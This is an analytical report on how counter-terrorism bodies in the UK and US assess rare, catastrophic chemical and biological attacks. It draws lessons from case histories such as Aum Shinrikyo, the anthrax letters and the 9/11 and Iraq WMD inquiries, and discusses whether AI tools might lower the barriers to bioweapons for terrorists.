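# Anticipating rare, catastrophic terrorist attacks: lessons from counter-terrorism practice for AI and other emerging technologies

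## Rare catastrophic attacks and the bodies that assess them

A low-probability, high-consequence attack is an act of terrorism that analysts judge unlikely in any given year but that would cause mass casualties or national disruption. The usual examples involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Governments have employed people to think about such attacks for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the officials who oversee them must now similarly judge whether AI systems could help someone carry out a chemical or biological attack, and how much to do about it in advance.

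Analysts can count and compare ordinary terrorist plots, but they have hardly any cases of terrorists killing on a large scale with CBRN weapons. *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (McCallum, 2022), a speech by the head of the UK domestic security service, MI5, reports that much of the service's caseload consisted of people who had radicalised themselves and wanted to mount simple attacks. MI5 and the police had stopped 37 late-stage plots since the start of 2017, eight of them since the previous annual update.

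### Why ordinary risk methods struggle

Insurers can estimate the expected cost of house fires by multiplying how often houses burn by the average loss. This method needs a long record of past events, which does not exist for rare attacks. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of some type of attack at 1 in 100 and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. If the first is right, the chance of twenty years without an attack is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If the second is right, it is about 98%. Twenty years without an attack would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.2, which is too little to settle a tenfold disagreement. A tenfold difference in the estimated risk can easily determine whether a stockpile of medicine is worth its price.

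Attackers and security services both keep secrets, which limits the record further. As McCallum noted, people who plan attacks alone often tell nobody and can move quickly from intent to violence. MI5 also keeps its methods confidential. Outside researchers who want to know how often anyone has seriously pursued a CBRN weapon have to rely on trials, leaks and whatever officials choose to release.

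Unlike a flood, an adaptive adversary can also watch the defences against it and change its plans in response. Years of military and intelligence pressure broke up the central structures of Al Qaeda and Islamic State, and both groups adapted by expanding through affiliates in unstable regions. Data on how they operated at their height describe organisations that no longer exist in that form, partly because of the defenders' own work.

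Success is also hard to measure. As security minister, Dan Jarvis told Parliament on 14 May 2026 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage plots since 2020 (*National security developments and the national threat level*). Such a count is about the best measure counter-terrorism has, but nobody can know how many of the 19 plots would have gone ahead or killed anyone. It also leaves out people who gave up early because the materials were too hard to get or the target was too well guarded. Success against catastrophic attacks is even harder to measure, because twenty years without one might reflect good defences, a lack of interest among terrorists, or luck, and the absence of attacks alone does not show which.

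### Intent, capability and vulnerability

Since the record is not enough to settle the matter, analysts assess an adversary's intent (what it wants to do) separately from its capability (what it is able to do). They do this because each can exist without the other. A group may want to kill thousands but have no competent members, while a trained microbiologist has relevant skills but almost always no wish to hurt anyone.

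Capability and intent also develop at different speeds and in no fixed order. McCallum said that right-wing extremists often sought weapons for their own sake, well before they had a particular target in mind. Because capability developed before intent, the risk was difficult to judge and MI5 had to intervene early. With CBRN weapons, the concern is more often that intent comes first. A few groups have wanted these weapons, but the difficulty of getting and using them has held most of those groups back. Concern about AI is therefore mainly about capability.

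Vulnerability describes the defender's side, namely how exposed a target is and how likely an attempt is to get through. Add the harm that would follow and the result is a common American shorthand:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat means intent and capability together. The formula is useful as a checklist but doubtful as arithmetic, because simple multiplication treats the terms as independent, which they are not when the adversary adapts. For example, guards at one station make it less vulnerable but may raise the threat to the next station on the line.

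CONTEST, the UK's counter-terrorism strategy, divides the work into four strands along roughly the same lines. Prevent addresses intent by trying to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. Pursue targets plots already under way, Protect reduces vulnerability, and Prepare limits the consequences of an attack that succeeds.

### Threat assessments, risk assessments and warnings

A threat assessment is a judgement about who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how soon. A risk assessment also covers vulnerability and consequences, so a government can compare terrorism with floods, pandemics and power failures and decide where to spend. The best-known British example is the National Risk Register, which describes each danger through a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The government updated the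 register in July 2026, and IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* (2026) highlighted its treatment of AI-driven cyber threats to infrastructure.

A threat assessment and a risk assessment can differ without either being wrong. Analysts may know of no group working on a biological weapon and so report a low threat, while a biological attack still ranks near the top of the risk assessment because it could kill so many people.

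A warning is narrower in that it goes to people who can act on it and concerns a danger that calls for action now or soon. BRFM's *Americans urged to ‘keep a low profile’ in UK amid terror threat*, which the local radio station ran on 17 November 2026, reported a warning with a named audience and a piece of advice. An accurate assessment does no good if the warning drawn from it reaches the wrong office, arrives late, or is so vague that nobody can tell what to do differently.

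### Who does the work in the UK and the US

In the UK, the central body is the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC). According to MI5's *The rise of the Islamist terrorist threat*, the government set it up in June 2003, when the threat from Al Qaeda was growing, and put it inside MI5's headquarters with representatives of around a dozen departments and agencies. Black Country Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* gives the number as 16. The arrangement is meant to let police officers, intelligence analysts and departmental specialists examine the same material together instead of each producing a separate view.

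MI5's *Countering terrorism* explains that JTAC independently assesses the threat and sets the national threat level, while MI5 runs the investigations. The police work alongside MI5 and make the arrests. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates planning for all kinds of emergencies, produces the National Risk Register. A biological attack therefore concerns both JTAC, because a terrorist might intend one, and the civil planners and health officials who would have to deal with an outbreak whatever its cause.

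The United States divides similar work among larger organisations. The National Counterterrorism Center, established in 2004, is the nearest counterpart to JTAC. Congress made it responsible for bringing together and analysing the government's intelligence on terrorism, except purely domestic terrorism, after the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that agencies had held pieces of information about the plot but had not combined them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation handles investigations inside the country.

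The center belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which has been shrinking. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the acting intelligence chief, Bill Pulte, announced a 30% staff cut on 28 July 2026 and that a fifth, "near final" round of terminations was under way. Specialists in rare attacks can look easy to cut because most years pass without such an attack, but the announcement alone does not show whether the cuts reached them.

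The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) focuses more on defence, including the security of borders, transport and infrastructure. It passes intelligence to state and local authorities and has carried out formal risk assessments of biological terrorism since the 2000s. The UK has kept a standing national threat scale, but in 2011 DHS replaced the colour-coded US scale, in use since 2002, with the National Terrorism Advisory System, under which it publishes alerts and bulletins with an end date.

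### What a threat level covers

ProtectUK, a police-backed advice service, defines the five levels of that British scale by likelihood in its guidance *Current terrorism threat level*. Low means that analysts think an attack is highly unlikely, moderate that it is possible but unlikely, substantial that it is likely, and severe that it is highly likely. JTAC uses critical when it thinks an attack is highly likely in the near future.

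JTAC chooses the threat level by considering the available intelligence, terrorists' capabilities and intentions, and the timescale. These factors do not include vulnerability or consequences, so the level is a one-word assessment of threat. It has no expiry date, and JTAC can change it whenever the information changes.

JTAC raised the level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, after a stabbing in Golders Green, north London, seriously injured two members of the Jewish community. The government's notice, *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026), also attributed the rise to a longer-term increase in the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups based in the UK. The level had last been severe between November 2021 and February 2022. It was still severe on 22 September 2026, according to the header of a Counter Terrorism Policing news page of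 that date, *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

"Severe" describes how likely an attack is, not how much harm it would do. The published wording gives no time period, although Jarvis told Parliament that severe means an attack is highly likely in the next six months. The authorities can raise the level to severe without knowing of a plot about to unfold. Shropshire Fire and Rescue Service's *UK Terrorism Threat Level Raised to SEVERE* called the April rise precautionary and said that no intelligence suggested an imminent attack. The level does not specify a place, target or weapon. It excludes threats from foreign states, though Jarvis has put that exclusion under review, and Northern Ireland-related terrorism within Northern Ireland has a separate level.

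A higher threat level has modest practical effects. It gives the authorities no additional powers and places no new restrictions on the public, as the news site JOE explained after the change. It does signal tighter security in public places and on transport, and ProtectUK (2026) said the police and their partners were working to protect businesses, venues and infrastructure as well as the public.

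The threat level is nearly useless as a guide to rare catastrophic attacks because a single rating covers every form of terrorism, and the most common forms determine it. If the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, planners would want to know at once, but a level already at "highly likely" because of knife and firearm plots would not change. Anyone concerned with such an attack needs a separate estimate of its likelihood.

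### Where AI comes in

Two kinds of AI tool matter here. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field, including the sciences. Biological design tools are more specialised. Researchers train them on biological data, such as protein sequences, to predict how molecules will behave or to propose new ones.

In his annual speech on 13 October 2026, MI5 chief McCallum named terrorists developing bioweapons, or even creating new pathogens, as the greatest worry about the misuse of AI, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). MI5 has also set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* welcomed. MI5 reports having caught more ordinary misuse, in which potential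 attackers tried to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. The worry about bioweapons concerns what terrorists might become able to do, and McCallum gave no known case of this in Reuters' summary.

### Two ways to be wrong

Someone assessing such a fear can miss a real threat or act on a false one. MI5 faces this problem daily. In 2022, McCallum described choosing which of hundreds of fragmentary leads to pursue, and accepted that the service would not find and stop every plot. Its workload has grown since. *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025) reported near-record volumes of terrorism investigations, and in May 2026 Jarvis told Parliament of record casework on terrorist plots, espionage and state-linked threats to individuals.

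A defender can always miss fewer plots by acting on weaker evidence, but this produces more false alarms. Better information can reduce both errors, though it is scarce when threats are rare. False alarms harm the people wrongly suspected and also occupy investigators who might otherwise have found the real plot.

When real plots are rare, even an accurate check can flag more false leads than real ones. Suppose that one lead in 1,000 is real, and that a check is right 99% of the time for both real and false leads. Applied to all 1,000 leads, the check will almost certainly catch the real one, but it will also flag about ten false ones. If each flag leads only to a discreet inquiry, ten wasted inquiries may be acceptable to stop a mass-casualty attack. It is much harder to defend arresting someone, halting a line of research or withdrawing a widely used AI model when about ten of every eleven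 flags are false.

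## Reading the record of chemical and biological terrorism

The number of false leads a check produces depends on how rare real plots are, and analysts have to estimate that rarity for chemical and biological attacks from a short, incomplete list of past cases. Some study one case in depth. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Others gather every case they can find and look for patterns. *Pick Your POICN*, the article that introduced the main database of such cases, observed that most scholarship on CBRN terrorism had relied on theorising or on a handful of prominent cases.

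Official assessments have often made little use of the record. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) acknowledged that governments had some reason to start from worst cases, since intelligence on bioterrorism was scarce. But it argued that American assessments gave little or no weight to what was known about real adversaries, and so could not show how worrying bioterrorism was compared with other threats.

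### What the main database contains

START, a terrorism research consortium led by the University of Maryland, maintains the database. Binder (2025) reports in *Foundational Datasets* that it now contains 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state actors pursued or used CBRN weapons, usually for ideological reasons. Of these events, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The others include plots that the plotters abandoned or the authorities stopped.

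START knows of 546 people killed and at least 5,845 injured by the weapons themselves. It could confirm such deaths in only 65 of the 284 attacks, but the true totals are probably higher because public information is incomplete. More than four in five attacks used a chemical agent. Only 28 used a biological agent, a category that includes toxins (poisons produced by living things).

The average is about eight attacks a year, but few years had close to that number. Apart from a cluster that China reported in 1998, the attacks came in three main surges: Aum Shinrikyo's in the early 1990s, Al Qaeda in Iraq's in 2007 and Islamic State's from 2014 to 2017. No year after 2017 had more than ten events of any kind. At least 122 of the attacks took place during active insurgencies, and Binder complains that for decades researchers have lumped insurgents' use of these weapons together with terrorism.

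Grouping unlike cases together can also make statistical results misleading. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) analysed 175 well-attested events from 1998 to 2011. A standard regression, which gives one number for the effect of each factor across all cases, linked religious extremism with a lower chance that a group had acquired a weapon rather than only sought one. When the researchers split that number into the contributions of groups of similar cases, one group, chemical cases in South Asia, contributed in the opposite direction. These cases were typified by a 2008 acid attack on schoolgirls in Kandahar, which has almost nothing in common with a biological weapons programme except that both count as CBRN.

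### What it leaves out

Plots are harder to count than attacks. *Breaking taboos*, an article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, notes that the Global Terrorism Database, which is better known than the START data, misses plots to use CBRN weapons. For 1990 to 2017, the START data contained 517 cases of pursuit and 224 uses, so a count of attacks alone would have missed more than half the record.

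Even a database that includes plots omits those that were never made public. START's researchers used no restricted government material and did not interview investigators, and some cases became public only years later. Countries also differ in how much they publish. Of the 541 individuals in a companion database of perpetrators, 187 operated in the United States. Binder thinks the openness of American courts explains this better than a real concentration of offenders there.

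Some of the public record is wrong. Breiger and colleagues blame conflicting reports, partisan sources and a habit of counting other kinds of events as CBRN terrorism. START therefore graded each event by how many competent and independent sources supported it, and just over half reached the top grade. The totals have also changed. In 2016 the database held 534 cases for the years to 2015. The later count was 517 even though it covered two more years, so START must have removed, merged or reclassified some cases.

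The choice of reference group, the set of cases an analyst treats as comparable, matters at least as much because it determines the base rate, or how often an event occurs in that set. The base rate is about eight a year for all CBRN attacks by ideological groups, less than one a year for biological attacks alone, and zero from 2012 to mid-2024 for biological attacks with anything other than a toxin. An analyst could defend any of the three as the starting point for estimating the likelihood of bioterrorism.

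Motive raises the same difficulty. START's main database leaves out clearly criminal cases, including four of the five toxin attacks aimed at the US president since 2012. A small trial database of criminal cases, mostly from 2014 to 2023, records 71 events, with at least 64 deaths and 3,180 injuries. START deliberately added some notable older cases, so the rates are not comparable with those in the main database. Still, an analyst studying what a lone person can do, rather than why, has little reason to exclude criminal cases.

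### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo matters to this subject because, unlike most terrorist groups, it had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and scientists recruited from among Japan's best graduates. According to *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, by Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, the cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 it killed 13 more on the Tokyo subway and injured over 5,800. A fourteenth victim of the subway attack died in 2020, according to iNFOnews' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

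The cult also had a biological weapons programme, which Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, calls the most extensive yet discovered by a non-state group. Repeated failures did not deter the cult.

*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) offers an influential organisational explanation. It argues that weapons programmes depend on intangible factors such as how people work together and share what they know, and that weaknesses in these areas held Aum back much as they had held back far larger state programmes. Much of the relevant skill is tacit knowledge, which written instructions do not fully capture and which people learn by working alongside someone who has it. Secrecy makes this knowledge harder to pass on, because members of a covert programme cannot freely consult outsiders or even one another.

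Aum, for example, lost know-how when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons, according to *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's later book on the subject. The American and Soviet programmes also had long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites. Legitimate science also relies on more than what gets published. One eight-page virology article drew on ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team.

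These barriers can be overcome, though. The Soviet programme built up an enormous stockpile despite rigid planning and faked results. Aum had far less time, but its chemical weapons, unlike its biological ones, did kill people. Police raided its headquarters two days after the subway attack, so nobody knows what it would have achieved with another ten years.

### The anthrax letters

In the weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress. Five people died. The Federal Bureau of Investigation eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US government biodefence researcher, had acted alone, although the letters' Islamist slogans had made Al Qaeda a natural suspect. Ivins died in 2008, so no court tested the Bureau's conclusion.

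If the bureau was right about Ivins, he faced almost none of the organisational obstacles that defeated Aum. He already had the training, legitimate access to a secure laboratory and years of experience among specialists, all of which Aum had tried to build for itself in secret. A terrorist group's failures are therefore weak evidence of what an insider could do. Security services also look for insiders differently, through vetting and supervision at the laboratory instead of surveillance of extremist networks.

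### Al Qaeda in Iraq and Islamic State

Al Qaeda in Iraq, which grew during the insurgency after the 2003 invasion, set off a series of chlorine bombs between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the network responsible, said the blasts, not the chlorine, were killing people. American forces killed or captured many of those involved. The chemical campaign relied on people and supplies that the group had trouble protecting while it was fighting a war.

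Its successor, Islamic State, was much stronger. At its height it had around 30,000 fighters, taxed a population larger than New York City's and drew recruits from around the world. It used chlorine dozens of times and produced mustard gas between 2015 and 2017. But its chemical weapons remained crude, and the attacks declined as it lost the cities it held.

Both efforts support Binder's view that insurgents deserve separate study. A group that holds territory can keep a workshop running longer than a cell hiding in a rented flat, and it may find even a poor chemical weapon useful against badly equipped soldiers. Binder expects such groups to become more capable as technical skills and materials spread. But they have shown very little sign of serious biological work, and any interest they had was exploratory.

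### The ricin plots

Ricin, a plant toxin, appears repeatedly in small plots, including three in Britain and Germany that did not result in a ricin attack. British police arrested Kamel Bourgass, a militant linked to Al Qaeda, over one of these plots in 2003. In 2016, a couple in Britain planned to use ricin and then turned to a bomb. German police arrested an Islamic State supporter in Cologne over another ricin plot in 2018.

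The most recent prominent case began in 2025, when police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor whom they linked to Islamic State's Afghan branch. A special court refused him bail in August 2026, according to Chavda (2026), *અમદાવાદ*, a court report in the newspaper *Gujarat Samachar*. The court held that a professional doctor must have known how serious ricin was. He was also accused of travelling with an illegal pistol and ammunition. Analysts should record the case as an allegation for now, because the refusal of bail is not a conviction.

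Three of these four plots ended in arrest and the other in a change of plan, so they do not show that the weapon itself failed. They are evidence that police can catch small cells early and that interest in ricin has lasted for more than twenty years. They are weaker evidence of what the plotters could have achieved if left alone.

### Why terrorists keep to guns and bombs

Most terrorists never try chemical or biological weapons. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, attributes this to caution. A failed attack can expose a network, waste scarce money and embarrass the group in front of its supporters. Testing a new method also takes time and gives the authorities more chances to notice. Groups therefore prefer cheap, proven methods. Guns and several types of bomb accounted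 for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

The death tolls seem to support this. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with firearms at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. That is nearly ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to one of the country's leading specialists. For an attacker without special skills, a gun was the more effective choice. The comparison is less informative about the worst case, because a contagious disease, unlike a shooting, can keep spreading after the attacker is stopped.

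Terrorists adopt new technology once others have made it easy to use. Byman and Subrahmanian call them "capable adopters" and point to Islamic State's skilful use of social media. Their conservatism is therefore a preference for what is reliable and available at the time, and they could switch to a different weapon if it became reliable.

Some of the abandoned plots fit this account. START knows of 32 CBRN plots that the plotters abandoned, and in 12 of them they went on to plan a conventional attack. Plotters can also switch from conventional weapons to chemical ones. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, taking orders from Islamic State in Syria, dropped a chemical plan and tried to bomb an aircraft instead. When that failed, it went back to a chemical plan, which the authorities stopped. Binder suspects that other conventional attackers may have considered CBRN weapons first and left no evidence of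 it.

### If the barriers stay high, and if they fall

If biological weapons remain as hard to develop as they were for Aum, the record is a fairly good guide. Planners should then expect CBRN attacks to be uncommon, mostly chemical and concentrated in wars, and to kill far fewer people than guns and explosives do. They should still keep some protection against a rare exception, but diverting large sums from countering ordinary terrorism would be hard to justify.

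Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defended this assumption in a January 2024 podcast summarised by George Mason University (2024). She argued that AI and other new tools do not remove the knowledge barrier, because using them takes new expertise. The history of state programmes gives her view some support, since better equipment did not prevent their organisational problems.

If the barriers do fall, the record's evidence about capability will be out of date, because Aum's failures happened under conditions that would no longer hold. Its evidence about intent will mostly still apply, and it is less reassuring. Aum, a rich cult, kept trying after repeated failure, and small cells have continued to seek ricin since at least 2003. Past attempts may even understate how much interest an easier weapon would attract, because they leave out the people who gave up early.

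The argument from terrorists' caution weakens in the same way. Groups choose guns partly because guns work better, so that choice can't be cited as a reason for confidence once the alternatives have improved. Another restraint depends less on technology. Byman and Subrahmanian note that even Islamic State had supporters it would not have wanted to infect, and that a large biological attack could easily defeat a political group's own aims. This does not restrain a cult that wants the world to end, or an individual who hates society at large and has no supporters to lose, and Byman and Subrahmanian regard such people as the greater danger.

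How far the barriers have fallen is disputed. In 2016 Eden asked whether the argument from tacit knowledge would survive new gene-editing tools, and proposed examining exactly when tacit knowledge is needed. AI makes that question more pressing. The CSIS brief says that advanced models increasingly outperform highly trained experts at narrow scientific tasks, including troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Such help used to come mainly from an experienced colleague, so the 2024 position now looks too confident. But a model does not provide a laboratory, materials or a competent organisation, and the brief predicts that in the near term AI will gradually help less capable people rather than suddenly remove every barrier.

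The anthrax case gives a rough idea of what can happen when an attacker is already past most of the barriers. If the FBI was right, one skilled person with good access could mount a biological attack without an organisation. That attack killed five people, so expertise and access did not by themselves produce a catastrophe. But this is a single case, and another insider might want to kill more people. Binder finds that sophisticated biological work by non-state actors is extremely rare and confined to criminal cases involving insiders. Any technology that gave outsiders an insider's abilities would make the anthrax letters a more relevant precedent than the ricin plots.

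Whether outsiders could use such help depends partly on their education, and many terrorists are well educated. Of the 79 men behind five major jihadist attacks between 1993 and 2005, more than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often engineering. START's data on CBRN perpetrators are much weaker. Of the 148 perpetrators whose education is known, 105 had at least some university education, but START has no information on the other 393. Newspapers are probably more likely to mention that a suspect is a doctor than that he left school at 16, so the known cases may well exaggerate how educated the whole group is.

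Education has not been a good predictor of harm either. START identified 12 individuals whose CBRN plots each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Crude attacks on this scale evidently do not require a degree. A biological weapon takes more expertise, and an engineering degree is no substitute for laboratory experience. But far more people have some technical education than are trained microbiologists with access to a secure laboratory, so a tool that helped only the educated could still greatly increase the number of potential attackers.

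## Learning from missed warnings and false alarms

Governments' mistakes are better documented than CBRN attacks, because official inquiries with access to secret papers have reconstructed the largest mistakes in detail. In September 2001 American agencies missed the deadliest terrorist attack in history. In October 2002 they told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which it turned out not to have.

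Inquiries have biases. Governments order them after disasters but seldom after successes, so they can't show how often the same habits did no harm. Their members also judge warnings already knowing what happened. Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied the 1941 Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event but obscure beforehand, with conflicting meanings.

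### The warnings of 2001

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes the many warnings the US government received before the attacks. Between 20 January and 10 September 2001, the president's daily intelligence brief carried more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. In late June an advisory warned that "spectacular" attacks were highly likely in the near term. On 6 August the brief included an article titled "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US", the first that year about a possible attack in the United States.

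Few of the threat reports gave a time, place, method or target, and most pointed to attacks overseas. The US government responded there by closing its embassy in Yemen, moving the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain and helping to launch operations involving 20 countries against al Qaeda cells.

Domestic agencies did very little. On 5 July their officials attended a briefing on the threat, and came away believing that they could tell their superiors about it but not send advisories to the field. An immigration official asked for a summary that she could share with field offices and never received one. The domestic agencies had no "playbook" for such threats, as agencies working abroad did, and nobody told them to write one. The commission concluded that the attacks fell into a gap between the foreign and domestic agencies. Foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats abroad, domestic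 agencies were waiting for evidence of cells already in the country, and nobody was looking for foreigners coming to attack targets at home.

Some leads were more precise, but they stayed in separate offices. By March 2000 the CIA had information that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al Qaeda operative, held a US visa and that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on the State Department's watchlist until 24 August 2001. Four days later an FBI analyst asked the New York office to find Mihdhar but marked the request "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a reply. Both men took part in the attacks. The commission listed ten such missed opportunities. However, it doubted that watchlisting alone would have prevented the attacks, because al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country.

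### What the commission meant by a failure of imagination

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* shows that several people had considered that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counter-terrorism at the White House, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists flew a plane towards a target in Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but had no mechanism for getting the president's orders on what to do next, and the exercise ended without a clear answer. Military planners later considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea as unrealistic and a distraction from their main subject, a war in Korea.

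In August 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also considered suicide hijacking. They judged it unlikely because it would give al Qaeda no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. The economist Thomas Schelling had described this kind of mistake in his preface to Wohlstetter's 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which warned of a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that planners have never examined looks strange, so they assume it is unlikely and don't examine it. Schelling's remark is a reason to look again at a strange scenario, but not to raise its estimated probability, since most strange scenarios really are improbable.

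Officials mainly failed to imagine the scale of an attack. Before September 2001, al Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and some officials saw the group as a nuisance. Clarke was among the most alarmed people in government, yet a week before the attacks even he asked colleagues to imagine hundreds of deaths, not thousands. The intelligence agencies' last joint estimate on terrorism before the attacks, in 1997, mentioned bin Laden in three sentences and did not mention al Qaeda.

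The CIA's head of counter-terrorism analysis until 1999 had argued against redefining the field around "catastrophic" terrorism because most terrorism was not catastrophic. He was right about the base rate, but it was a poor guide to the case that mattered most. He had also interpreted warnings of catastrophe as referring only to chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, which left out the use of airliners as weapons.

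The commission's remedy was to make imagination a bureaucratic routine. It drew on a method that intelligence agencies had developed against the Soviet Union after Pearl Harbor:

1. Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack.
2. Identify indicators for the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those indicators where feasible.
4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least arrange for earlier warning.

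The commission reasoned that analysts working from the enemy's side, as red teams created after the attacks now do, would soon have seen that the plotters needed someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Agencies would then have treated flight training as an indicator and looked for reports of it. The FBI in Arizona produced one such report in July 2001. In August the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school. CIA leaders received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but it had no effect on warning.

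This reconstruction is persuasive, but it starts with the scenario that came true, whereas analysts in 1999 would have needed indicators for many others as well. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, and probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings. Wohlstetter explained Pearl Harbor similarly. American officials had plenty of relevant intelligence in 1941, but it was mixed with much more irrelevant and misleading material, which she called noise. They expected an attack but thought it most likely in Southeast Asia, much as officials in 2001 expected an attack but looked for it abroad.

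The commission found that analysts had neglected the four steps, with the important exception of regularly applying them to al Qaeda's efforts to get CBRN weapons. Analysts used the steps where they already expected a catastrophe, so how well the method works depends on which dangers people think to apply it to.

### The weapons Iraq did not have

After September 2001, American leaders feared above all that a hostile state would give terrorists a weapon of mass destruction. The anthrax letters made this seem more plausible. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had a larger biological weapons capability than before the 1991 Gulf War, and held between 100 and 500 metric tons of chemical agents. The *Report to the President of the United States* (2005),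 by the WMD Commission that President George W. Bush had appointed, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

An earlier miss helped to cause the false alarm. After the Gulf War, analysts discovered that they had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme and missed some of its chemical stores, and they were determined not to repeat the mistake. The regime had not changed and kept obstructing inspectors, so analysts assumed it was hiding weapons. The commission considered this a reasonable working hypothesis, but over time analysts stopped treating it as one. They accepted weak evidence for it and explained away evidence against it. The commission thought it unlikely that weapons specialists would ever have asked whether Saddam Hussein was bluffing or had suspended his programmes until sanctions ended.

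The evidence was also much weaker than it looked. The case on biological weapons depended heavily on a source codenamed Curveball. According to the commission, no American intelligence officer had met him. CIA officials failed to pass on new doubts about him before Secretary of State Colin Powell made the case against Iraq at the United Nations in February 2003. The president's daily briefs repeated material from very few sources under striking headlines, which gave the impression that many reports agreed.

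In Britain, the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, found similar faults. It concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks of usable chemical or biological weapons, if it had any, but was carrying out illicit research and intended to resume its programmes once sanctions weakened. The Joint Intelligence Committee, Britain's senior assessment body, continued to mention Iraqi plague weapons in its papers until March 2003, shifting between "possibly" and "probably" although it received little new intelligence. Butler's committee was surprised that nobody re-evaluated the intelligence when United Nations inspectors kept finding little in early 2003.

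Brian Jones, a defence intelligence specialist, had objected that the language in the government's public dossier on Iraq was too certain. His superiors overruled him on the basis of a report that they did not let him or his staff see. Butler's committee concluded that Jones had been right. It also found that the dossier omitted vital warnings about the limits of the intelligence (RFE/RL, 2004).

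The fear that Iraq would arm terrorists also depended on a judgement that the regime and al Qaeda would work together. The Joint Intelligence Committee had made clear that there were contacts between them but no evidence of co-operation. Britain joined the invasion even though it had good analysis of that link.

The inquiries disagree more with some of their critics than with one another. Analysts told the WMD Commission that political pressure had not changed their judgements, though the commission thought their working environment discouraged scepticism. The commission had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The US Senate's intelligence committee also blamed poor analysis and "group think" rather than pressure, but the Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that the role of the White House and Downing Street should be examined too. If leaders had largely made up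 their minds, better analysis would have been only a partial remedy.

The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. The war, begun in response to a false alarm, also helped to create al Qaeda in Iraq, the group that later set off the chlorine bombs.

Acting on weak intelligence can be justified. Butler's committee concluded that the British government was right to take precautions against Iraqi plague and another suspected agent in 1990 and 1991, even though there were reasons to doubt the sources. Protecting troops who may face a weapon is a much smaller commitment than invading a country, so it needs less evidence. The "one-percent doctrine" associated with Vice President Dick Cheney called for responding to a tiny chance of catastrophe as if it were a certainty, with little regard for how large a commitment the response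 required.

### Would more imagination have helped?

People often conclude from the attacks of September 2001 that counter-terrorism needs more imagination. Robson Morrow, Kolbe and Mowatt-Larssen (2022), in *Countering Terrorism With “Blue Sky” Thinking*, attribute many strategic surprises to a failure of imagination and recommend more attention to low-probability, high-impact events. Their paper reports on a conference in Jordan where 129 experts discussed future threats, including suicide drones and assassinations that new technology might make possible.

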